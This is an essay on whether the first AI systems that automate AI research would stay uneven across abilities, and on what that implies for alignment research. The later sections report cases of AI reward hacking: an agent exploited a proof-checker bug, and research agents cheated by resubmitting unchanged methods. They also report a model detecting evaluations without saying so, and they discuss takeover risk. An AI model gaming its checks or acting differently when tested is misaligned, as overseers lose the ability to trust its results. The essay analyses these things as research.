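The gap also depends on the units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has steps of a known size, so an increase from 10 to 20 may not be worth the same as one from 20 to 30. If the toy example used a logarithmic scale, the gap wouldn't grow, because 10 is to 3 as 20 is to 6. Other abilities would pass the human bar at the same moment on either scale. It is therefore much better to ask whether the AI is worse than a competent person than whether it is getting more jagged.

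Whether abilities that nobody trains for stay weak depends on how much they improve when research ability improves. If they gain a share c of every gain in research ability, they reach the bar when research ability reaches 5 ÷ c.

| Carry-over (c) | Research ability when others reach the bar |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8.3 |
| 30% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 50 |
| None | Never |

Now suppose a system needs a research ability of 12 to drive RSI. With 60% carry-over, its other abilities are at 7.2 by then, and it is better than people at everything. With 30%, they are at 3.6, so the system starts the loop while it is still worse than people at other things. But if driving RSI takes a research ability of 20, 30% carry-over brings the other abilities to 6, which is above human level, before the loop starts. Paleka's premises don't fix either number, so they can't establish that the first system will be below human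 level at anything.

The toy example is also too pessimistic in assuming that a language model's other abilities start from zero. If pretraining has already brought them to 3, then with 30% carry-over they pass the bar when research ability reaches 6.7. This is probably more realistic for many kinds of writing and office work, but robot control presumably starts much lower.

It is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that carry-over continues at the same rate forever, when carry-over may stop. Better coding helps a model control a robot until the programs are as good as they can be, and any further improvement has to come from something else. If carry-over stopped after adding 4 units to an ability that started at zero, that ability would never reach the bar, however good the research became.

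Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the term "jagged frontier", makes a similar objection to Pueyo. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, he argues that AI might become superhuman in many areas without ever fully covering what people do. His main example is that language models don't permanently remember what they learn on a task. He also describes a project in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 medical reviews in two days, which would have taken people about 12 work-years. It was more accurate than the human reviewers, but people still had to handle a few cases because it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data.

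The memory example is a good objection to Pueyo, since more of the same training might not fix that weakness. The medical example is much weaker, because a language model can send an email and GPT-4.1 only lacked access. That kind of weakness can disappear as soon as somebody changes the permissions.

### Which weaknesses to expect in the first system

Paleka's argument holds as a claim about relative ability. The first system to drive RSI will very likely be better at AI research than at most other things, because developers want that ability, can check much of the work, and see only part of the gains carry over to other abilities.

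Whether the first system to automate AI research will be worse than people at other things has to be argued separately for each ability. The ability needs to have started low, gained little from better coding and reasoning, and attracted little training of its own. The system is most likely to stay weak at manual work, at least if it has no controller that somebody else trained. It could plausibly also stay weak at jobs that depend on unwritten local knowledge, like the grant administrator's. It is unlikely to stay weak at ordinary office work, since models already do much of it and companies can sell every improvement.

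The best models went from poor scores on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly perfect ones in about half a year, so a weakness has a good chance of lasting until RSI starts only if RSI starts soon or the weakness is hard to fix. A forecaster who expects full automation of AI research in 2027 can reasonably expect more of today's weaknesses to remain at that point than one who expects it in 2032.

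## Decide whether a weakness inside the research process can last

A company can leave its model bad at controlling robots for years without slowing its research, but it has good reason to fix a weakness that delays every new model. As AI speeds up the rest of the research, that weakness causes a growing share of the remaining delay, so the company gains more by fixing it. If this simple argument is right, no weakness in the research process should last long.

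Ethan Mollick, writing about AI in general in One Useful Thing, argues that a system works only as well as its worst component, so AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their models back. Mathematical ability, for example, improved rapidly once it was an obvious obstacle. Mollick calls such an obstacle a "reverse salient", a term he borrows from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Solving that problem can let the whole system jump forward. Language models could already research and summarise a topic, but they had to write code to draw each slide of a presentation, and the slides were dull. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro largely removed this obstacle because it could draw a whole slide as a picture.

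In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) point out that AI got better at coding after developers put a lot of effort into it. They expect research skills to improve the same way.

But in mathematics and image-making, people can usually tell a good result from a bad one fairly quickly. Effort improves an ability only if there is a signal to train on. If nobody can tell which of two research plans is better, spending ten times as much on training research taste may achieve very little. How long a weakness lasts therefore depends on its cause. The durations in the table are rough judgements, counted from when the weakness starts to slow research.

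| Kind of weakness | Why it persists | Example from AI research | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected | Nobody has trained the ability, although a usable score exists | Working through many tasks in one session | Months |
| Unscored | Developers want the ability but have no reliable reward for it | Choosing research problems | One to several years, with the easily scored parts improving first |
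| Structural | The system's design limits the ability | Learning permanently from experience | Until somebody finds a better design |

### Neglected: working without a fresh start

An AI agent on a research team does one task after another while its conversation, notes and files accumulate. Most tests and most reinforcement learning start each task in a fresh session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) removed the fresh starts from two existing tests, one of personal-assistant tasks and one of software repairs. Agents did up to 40 tasks in a single session, with the same tasks and grading as before.

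Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well as before. DeepSeek v4 Pro, which had matched them on separate software tasks, lost 5.9 percentage points on average. Some of the mistakes came from reusing old scripts. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. A research agent that reuses an old data-loading script could likewise train a model on only part of its data.

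Letting the models keep far more of their history made all three worse at the software tasks, but training helped. Froger and colleagues trained a small Meta model on assistant tasks placed in the middle of long sessions, then tested it on software repairs, which the training hadn't included. It scored 6.0 points lower in a continuous session than with fresh starts. When they instead trained the model on the same data one task at a time, the gap was 21.9 points.

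This was possible because the tasks already had graders, although people still had to write and check 27,000 practice scenarios. A developer that found that such a weakness was slowing its research could include similar training in its next model. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from poor to nearly perfect in about six months, which also suggests that such weaknesses last months rather than years.

### Unscored: judging work that has no answer key

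METR's *Research Update* (2025) points out that a program can test whether code runs but can't easily test whether its documentation is clear. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that an open-ended request can have many valid answers that each meet only part of it. A single score doesn't show which parts of an answer were good.

Developers increasingly use rubrics for such tasks. A rubric divides quality into specific criteria, a second model checks each one, and the results add up to a reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that one group got better results by combining rubrics for open-ended questions with ordinary scores for problems with a definite answer than by using either alone.

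Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *QUBRIC* that a vague question tends to produce a vague rubric. Simply narrowing the question can make things worse, because the new version may refer to invented details that no model can verify. Every answer then fails, so all attempts score the same and the model learns nothing. *QUBRIC* instead rewrites each question around a concrete scenario, using key points from a stronger model.

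A laboratory could treat research decisions the same way, replacing "What should we work on next?" with "Which of these experiments would best distinguish two explanations of this result?" A judge can score answers to the second question much more reliably. But whoever wrote that question has already decided that the result deserves an explanation, which was the harder part of the original question.

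*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, but that with rubrics the results depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Occasional random mistakes should largely average out over many attempts. A judge that consistently scores fashionable proposals higher is much more harmful, because it trains the model to write them.

Some tasks look impossible to score only because the attempts are so bad. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models to reproduce the same published AI safety experiment and checking each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023, the attempts were so far from correct that the checklist would have been little help in telling them apart. All three of GPT-5.6's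 attempts succeeded.

So current models' poor research ideas don't prove that developers will never be able to train for better ones. However, the checklist of 14 requirements was possible because the experiment dated from 2018 and its design was known, and nobody can write such a list for a discovery that hasn't been made.

#### Are long coding tasks any easier to score?

Coding may be the easy case only when the tasks are short. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI research becomes automated very quickly. In a discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post about that scenario, the post's writer doubted that a company could rapidly improve a model at vague tasks if it had trouble judging the results, however fast it progressed elsewhere.

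Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario, replied that he expected less jagged progress. He agreed that a few hours of coding may be easier to automate than a few hours of vaguer work. But a coding project that takes people months often has vague goals too, and it may have no intermediate results that are easy to check. Training AI for such projects could then be about as hard as training it for other vague work, in which case AI wouldn't automate the coding projects much earlier.

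If Lifland is right, full automation of coding will come later than scores on short tasks suggest, and the system that achieves it will be less uneven. Ryan Greenblatt went further in the same discussion, arguing that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match people in most basic cognitive skills, including learning from few examples. It could then pick up other kinds of work quickly.

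Some recent evidence counts against Lifland's argument. The best models can now move a large program to a different programming language in a week, or recreate one that took people years. These projects are long, but the original program shows what the result should do, so a model can check its work as it goes. Long projects seem hard to score mainly when nobody has decided what the finished product should be. Lifland's argument is therefore much stronger for deciding what to build than for building it. Research involves a lot of both, and METR's longest tasks come with clear instructions, so they don't settle whether the argument holds for research.

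#### Plans that take years

Planning over very long periods may be the slowest of the unscored abilities to improve. Pfau argues in *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)* that there are few situations where such plans matter and few opportunities to train on them with frequent feedback. The ability to think further ahead may be general, but any long plan depends on knowledge of its field.

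A laboratory can time fifty versions of a small training program in an afternoon. If it runs fifty two-year research programmes at once, it has to wait two years for fifty results, many of them affected by luck. More computers would let it run more programmes at once, but the results would still take two years. Simulations could help if anyone could build one that predicts how a real research programme turns out.

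But the loop may not need such long plans. A laboratory that improves its models every few weeks can often plan a few weeks at a time and change direction when something fails. Poor long-range planning would do more harm when an early decision is hard to reverse, such as the design of a model that takes months to train.

### Structural: learning from experience

Because language models don't permanently learn from their work, a new copy of an agent can repeat an old mistake unless it has notes on that mistake.

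*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well notes and saved skills make up for this. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task is a series of five assignments from one job, and later assignments build on earlier ones. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

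These low figures partly reflect the rule that one failure ends the series. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete all five 24% of the time (0.75^5) and pass about 46% of all assignments. The result is therefore close to what we would expect from an agent that neither improves nor gets worse. It could also come from an agent that learns while the assignments get harder, so we can't tell from the totals alone how much the agent learned.

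*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments. It proposes leaving the model unchanged and improving its external memory, including how the agent organises and uses what it has stored. This makes it important to check that the stored lessons are true. Several existing methods check them by repeating the task, which *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes as costly and often infeasible once the environment has changed. In AI research, a lesson about which settings make training unstable might hold for one model but not the next, and checking it may require another training run.

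A developer can also train its next model on records of what the current one did. This makes the lessons permanent, but only months later. The missing ability therefore probably slows the loop without stopping it.

It is very hard to predict how long the weakness will last, because a new design could appear next month or take ten years. Mollick notes that many companies are working on the problem and that it may be harder than they expect. Some of the weakness may also come from too little training of the right kind rather than from the design, since Froger and colleagues got a model to handle its recent history better through training alone.

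### What each workaround costs

The simplest way for a research organisation to deal with an AI's weakness, without waiting for it to disappear, is to give the weak task to a person. Coey models this with a project whose output is the product of the quality of its parts, so one bad part greatly reduces the total. Suppose AI scores 0.99 on two parts and 0.3 on a third, while a person scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. Working alone, the person achieves 0.58 and the AI 0.29. If the AI does the first two parts and the person does the third, the result is 0.88.

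In this example, jaggedness does little harm, but only because the parts can be separated easily and somebody knows who should do each one. Some jobs mix the AI's best and worst skills so closely that it has to do all of the work or none of it. People's time is also limited. If a laboratory's agents need 200 decisions a day and each takes an hour, making them is full-time work for 25 people. In Mollick's medical review example, missing files and unpublished data accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to be available to get the files and data.

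Another model or a tool can do a task that the system does badly, without taking anyone's time. For example, a database can store results that a model would lose, and a second model can check the first one's analysis for mistakes. But the laboratory has to build and maintain the connection to the tool or second model, and two models with similar training may miss the same mistakes.

The laboratory can also change the task so that a program can check it. It might replace "find a better way to train our model" with "reduce the error of this small model within a day". Coey expects companies to build whole sequences of tasks out of steps that AI does reliably. But the program won't check anything the new task leaves out, such as whether the method still works on a large model.

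Finally, the AI can make many attempts instead of one good one. This takes more computing power, and someone or something still has to recognise the good attempt. It works best when a single success is enough, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can easily check, but it doesn't help when a single failure does irreversible damage.

### Reliability over a hundred steps

An AI system can also be good at every step of a project but unreliable over the whole project. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and the result is right only if every step is right. If the system gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the project correctly 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, this rises to 90%.

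A laboratory can make the same improvement by checking the work instead of using a better model. If about 1% of steps are wrong, and a check catches 90% of those errors without rejecting any correct steps, then redoing each step that fails leaves about one accepted step in a thousand wrong.

| Method | Chance that all 100 steps are right | Average work |
|---|---|---|
| No checking, 99% per step | 37% | 100 steps |
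| No checking, 99.9% per step | 90% | 100 steps |
| Check each step and redo detected errors, 99% per step | 90% | 101 steps and 101 checks |
| Repeat each step until one answer leads by two votes, 99% per step | 99% | 204 steps |
| Restart the whole project until a perfect final check passes, 99% per step | Nearly 100% | 273 steps and about three final checks |

On long projects, checking each step early takes much less work than restarting from the beginning after an error. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps would be entirely correct, so restarting until one succeeded would be impractical.

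Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs that takes more than a million moves with 20 discs. They asked separate copies of a small model for each move and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead. They also threw out answers that were very long or wrongly formatted, since these were often signs of confusion. The system made every move correctly, although one took 18 rounds of voting.

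If a model is right with probability p, and the main alternative is a single wrong answer, the correct answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At p = 0.99 and k = 2, this is 99.99%. But when the model is usually wrong, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer, from 40% to 31% if p is 0.4. Voting can therefore remove occasional errors in code or arithmetic, but it will only confirm a mistaken belief about which experiment matters.

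Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy and divided the puzzle into steps in advance, but working out the steps is a large part of research. The assumption that errors are independent often fails too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models became less accurate as tasks got longer, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Making the models larger didn't solve this by itself. Using a fresh copy of the model for each step avoids the problem but loses any useful knowledge from earlier steps.

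The calculation can also be too pessimistic. Many research mistakes ruin only one experiment, and a good researcher notices strange results and rechecks the work. A laboratory needs the highest reliability in the few steps whose errors affect everything that follows, such as the check that keeps test answers out of the training data.

### How to sort a weakness

An evaluator can find out how much a weakness matters by following an improvement from idea to release and looking for steps that use the weak ability. If no step uses it, the weakness doesn't affect the loop. If the AI can still do those steps, slowly or with a workaround, the weakness slows the loop. If successor models would stop improving unless a person did one of the steps, the weakness blocks full automation. While people do that step, the weakness only slows research, though even a small share of human-only work eventually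 limits how fast research can go.

| Weakness | What happens without people | Effect on the software loop |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling robots | No research step uses it | Does not matter |
| Lasting learning from experience | Notes and retraining partly replace it | Slows it |
| Choosing research goals | Agents can keep improving existing scores until those stop being useful | Slows it at first and may block it later |
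| Recognising invalid experiments | False gains enter each new model and real progress stops | Blocks it |

The last row describes an AI that almost never recognises an invalid experiment. If the AI catches most of them, the weakness only slows the loop, so the evaluator has to measure how severe a weakness is as well as identify it. Greenblatt points out that AI could do the same work many times faster than a person, so an ability at the level of a competent person may not be a weakness.

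To decide whether a weakness can last, the evaluator should remove people from the research process, at least on paper. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But people there still compensate for whatever the AI does badly.

The sorting also has to be repeated as research gets faster. Suppose a human decision takes two days of a 20-day research cycle. Automating it would speed up the cycle by only 11%, so the company may reasonably leave it alone. If AI then cuts the other 18 days to two, the decision takes up half the cycle, and automating it would double the pace. The company will then have a strong reason to fix the weakness, but it still can't train the ability without a usable signal.

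## Forecast what happens to the weak areas once the loop runs

Suppose a company hands its AI research to AI systems that are excellent at research but poor at running a shop or planning a military campaign. Neither weakness slows the software loop, so the company can keep the loop running without fixing them. What happens to these weaknesses depends on what the company uses these systems for and whether they can learn a job without doing it.

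Some forecasters expect the gaps to close within a year or two. Others expect them to close field by field, only as fast as AI systems get experience of real work. The loop could also run into the limits of today's kind of AI and leave some gaps open until somebody finds another kind.

### Automated researchers turn to other fields

Paleka's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* implies that the neglected abilities would improve suddenly, because companies would turn to them with far more research capacity than any company has today.

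The best reason to expect a sudden change is that a company can redirect its artificial researchers very quickly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, point out that training human researchers takes years. A company could assign about 20 times as many artificial researchers to a problem within hours by taking computers away from other work.

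Fixing a model's weaknesses can also be fairly routine. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments, describes each environment as a week's work for an engineer who has found a particular failure in a leading model. If bookkeeping needed 2,000 such fixes, one engineer would need about 40 years to make them, but 2,000 equally good agents could finish in a week.

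The weakest step is assuming that the agents would know what to repair. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how fast a weakness can disappear, but those games come with a score and unlimited practice. In bookkeeping, somebody has to notice that the model made a mistake and know what it should have done. An agent that never hears from the client may not find out about the mistake.

### Each field needs its own practice

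Reed thinks the models lack practice, and that more researchers can't supply it. For most jobs, companies have no record of people doing the work. The internet is full of advice on negotiating, for example, but has very few records of what negotiators saw, considered and tried at each step. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work. Reed compares learning other jobs from text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude can write convincing advice about the card game Dominion, but isn't very good at playing it.

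Automated researchers might get around this by inventing a method that learns from much less data. Reed replies that in most fields the relevant data don't exist, so even a method that learned a thousand times as much from each example would have nothing to learn from.

They might also build simulations to practise in. Reed doubts that agents who don't understand a job could tell whether a simulation resembled it. Some of the facts they need don't exist until somebody acts. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product before a company offers it, so even a perfect record of the past would leave this out.

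A system that learned on the job, as people do, would not need to be prepared for each field. But Reed argues that the agents would need varied real problems to tell which of two learning methods was better, which an isolated data centre does not have.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI system to raise its own test scores and only appear to approach superintelligence. There is good evidence for this danger. Reed reports that maintainers of the software in SWE-bench would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where an agent exploited a bug in the proof checker to swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although some agents objected and eventually staged a boycott.

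Reed's argument applies much better to an isolated data centre than to a real AI company, which has customers in many occupations. Genewein and colleagues think interactions with millions or billions of users could supply a lot of useful training data. Reed agrees that models can learn from real use, so they mostly disagree about how long it takes.

The claim that the relevant data don't exist is also too strong. The best general language models can already do some tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, and a better learning method could build on whatever ability a model already has in a field. A company could also test such a method in fields where it does have records. For example, it could withhold all its tax law data from the system, let the system learn from its first few cases, and compare its performance with a new employee's. A method that passed this test in twenty fields would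 have a good chance of working in the next one.

Practice would still take longer in some fields than in others. Ten thousand copies of a model, each running a shop, would together get almost two centuries of experience in a week. They would soon learn how to set prices, but they would need years to find out which leases were a mistake. Records of other people's decisions can't fully replace this experience. Genewein and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that watching someone else act is sometimes not enough to learn how to make decisions, for instance because the record leaves out what that person knew.

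### The loop reaches the end of the present approach

The 2025 LessWrong post *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes a case in which AI automates AI research but never becomes generally intelligent. Most research on language models varies and combines known techniques, and researchers can easily check whether a change lowered the loss or raised a benchmark score. A system without original ideas could therefore try one variation after another and discard the failures. It would soon find most of the improvements that the present approach allows, and then progress would stop.

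The resulting system might take only hours to do familiar work that would take a person a thousand years, yet still fail at simple arithmetic or be unable to think of anything new. The post's main evidence is that language models kept failing at simple trick questions, such as altered versions of well-known riddles. Each new model fixed particular failures, but new ones of the same kind appeared. These riddles take only a minute, which suggests that models don't struggle only with long tasks.

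The writer considered this scenario unlikely and gave its more dramatic versions about a 5% chance, mainly because language models seemed unable to automate even current kinds of research. That objection looks much weaker now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

It is harder to say whether models still lack original ideas. The post expected that they might automate formal mathematics without original ideas, by drawing on far more known results than a person can remember. On this view, even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show originality. But the writer admits having no precise definition of innovation, and it is unclear what would count as original if a proof mathematicians had sought for over 160 years does not.

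Genewein and colleagues discuss a more specific version, which they call the abstraction barrier. AI systems learn from concepts people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. They ask what a modern model would discover if its training text contained only pre-Newtonian science, and find it highly improbable that it would arrive at general relativity. But the comparison is unfair to the model, because nobody in that period could have done so either. People needed centuries of new instruments and experiments, and the model has only the books.

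The barrier could still slow the loop, because testing a new concept against the physical world takes time. Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open question, and add that large groups of human-level systems might surpass human organisations even if no single system gets past the barrier.

This forecast's weakest claim is that progress would stop for long. Systems that can't invent the next approach could still help people find it, and the post itself says that useful research assistants would bring it closer. Clark expects that, if scaling trends continue, models may even become creative enough to open new research paths themselves.

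Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that general intelligence could be close even if it requires a new approach, because the delay depends on how new the approach has to be. It lists landmarks including modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024. These advances differ greatly in size, so the shrinking intervals between them aren't a trend to extrapolate. If the new approach is about as large an advance as reasoning models were, the delay might be short.

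### Ahead of people but still unlike them

A gap can also last after the weak abilities pass the human level. In *The shape of AGI* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expected AI systems to remain very different from people long after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). Barak uses the term for a system that does most of the tasks in most remote jobs better than the median worker.

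Barak's first reason is that ability grows roughly with the logarithm of computing power. GPT-4 took an estimated 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, but Barak compares the improvement to the difference between a high-school and a college student. The second reason is that no single number describes how well a system does a job. A model that performs half as well as a person is usually better than people at some parts of the job and much worse at others, and more computing improves each part by a different amount.

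Barak assumed that self-improvement would speed up this process without otherwise changing it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts both hardware and software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, another hundredfold increase would take two years. If the loop raised growth to a thousandfold a year, the same increase would take eight months. The weak abilities would improve sooner, but so would the strong ones, so the system's abilities could stay just as uneven.

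Barak's best-known example is that GPT-4 did well on school exams but lost at noughts and crosses. It is now out of date, because the best models solve the much harder ARC-AGI-3 games, but his general point about uneven ability is still plausible. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models already are. They use the term "artificial superintelligence" only for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. A system could be far better than people in most fields and still fall short of that standard because of a few weak ones.

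Jobs may also change more slowly than AI abilities. Barak notes that translators kept working long after machine translation became good, often by checking a machine's first draft. So Paleka could be right about a sudden rise in ability even if most people's jobs changed gradually.

### What the first year would show

Paleka expects companies to neglect fields other than AI research at first, so a weakness that nobody has tried to fix is not evidence against weak areas improving quickly. An evaluator should look at what happens once a company tries to fix it.

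| Forecast | First-year observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The gaps close quickly | Thousands of agents work on several neglected fields, and test scores rise, but customers find the work no better |
| The gaps close field by field, with practice | A system with no practice at a job, and no records of people doing it, matches experienced workers in its first real assignments |
| The loop stops at the limits of the present approach | The agents devise a way of learning that no person had proposed, it works in a full-size model, and a long-standing kind of failure disappears |

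If the gaps remain, the evaluator still has to find out whether the system lacks practice or can't learn the job. The company could let it do one job for a year, with access to everything a human employee sees. If it becomes good, it lacked practice, but if it keeps making the same simple mistakes, the present approach may be at fault.

A slowdown in AI progress would not by itself show that the approach had reached its limits, because a shortage of computing power for experiments would cause a similar slowdown.

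### Research on making AI safe

The weak area with the highest stakes is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. If the loop speeds up everything except alignment, each new model will be more capable without being any easier to trust.

AI systems can already do some of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten failures, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with whatever a user believes. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and trained the model for about half an hour per attempt. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw.

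Each test measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed, and the score was the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This rewards methods that change the behaviour in general. When the agents worked towards a single test, the gains didn't generalise, which fits Reed's warning about test scores.

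Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, with several tests, the agents succeeded on all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap depending on the failure. Their leading methods also helped on a test they had not known about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For seven of the failures, the agents' best method also beat the best idea proposed by a group of 28 experienced safety researchers. This took the agents 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

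Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Models judge safety proposals poorly in *TASTE*, but good judgement matters less when an agent costs about $4 an hour and can just test its next idea.

Chen and colleagues also tried a setup closer to RSI, in which a weaker model aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the comparison covers only the same ten failures.

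#### Failures that nobody can measure yet

The agents could work on these ten failures because people had already noticed them, defined them and built tests for them. A new kind of failure has no test, so the agents have no score to improve. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it.

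Other failures may appear only when an AI system works by itself for days. If each of the 150 attempts had taken a week to judge, the five agents would have needed 30 weeks instead of two days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects this difference across the whole field. Capability research has clear scores. A model that notices it is being tested can fake good behaviour but not a high level of ability. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity showed signs that the model knew it was being tested in 29% of test transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. Alignment researchers also have to settle questions that experiments can't answer, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it disagree.

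Adding AI supervisors may not solve the problem, because they have to be trustworthy too. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would write about 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 people could read full-time. People would have to rely on AI summaries, but a reliable AI summariser is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce.

Some tests would also be too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of AISI's alignment team, suggests that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely learn from the outcome. For example, researchers can't safely test whether a very capable model would seize control by giving it a real opportunity. Reed's argument about practice applies especially strongly to such failures, because practising on them would be too dangerous.

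*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even without deliberate sabotage, AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, because much of the work has no clear standard of success.

The philosopher Will MacAskill is more hopeful because he thinks sudden leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, so there should be a period when people can use huge amounts of AI labour to align the next models. Lermen disputes this in an earlier post, *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*. Who is right depends partly on how fast the loop runs, because a company that gets a much stronger model every few weeks has little time to study each one.

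Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a more detailed plan. People would first automate the experimental work, where results are easier to check, and then use that automation to improve their methods for evaluating everything else, such as ways to detect a model that is hiding its aims. Chen and colleagues provide good evidence for the first step, and they show that Lermen's difference doesn't apply equally to all alignment research. The second step is untested, and it requires companies to use computing power for alignment when they could use it to make their models more capable.

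Honesty among the automated researchers also matters. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

An evaluator can check in the first year whether alignment research is keeping up. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on earlier generations' failures to predict the next generation's. The company could publish such predictions before each release and compare them with the failures found over the following six months. If the predictions missed the most serious failures, high scores on the known failures would be a poor reason to let that model build its successor.
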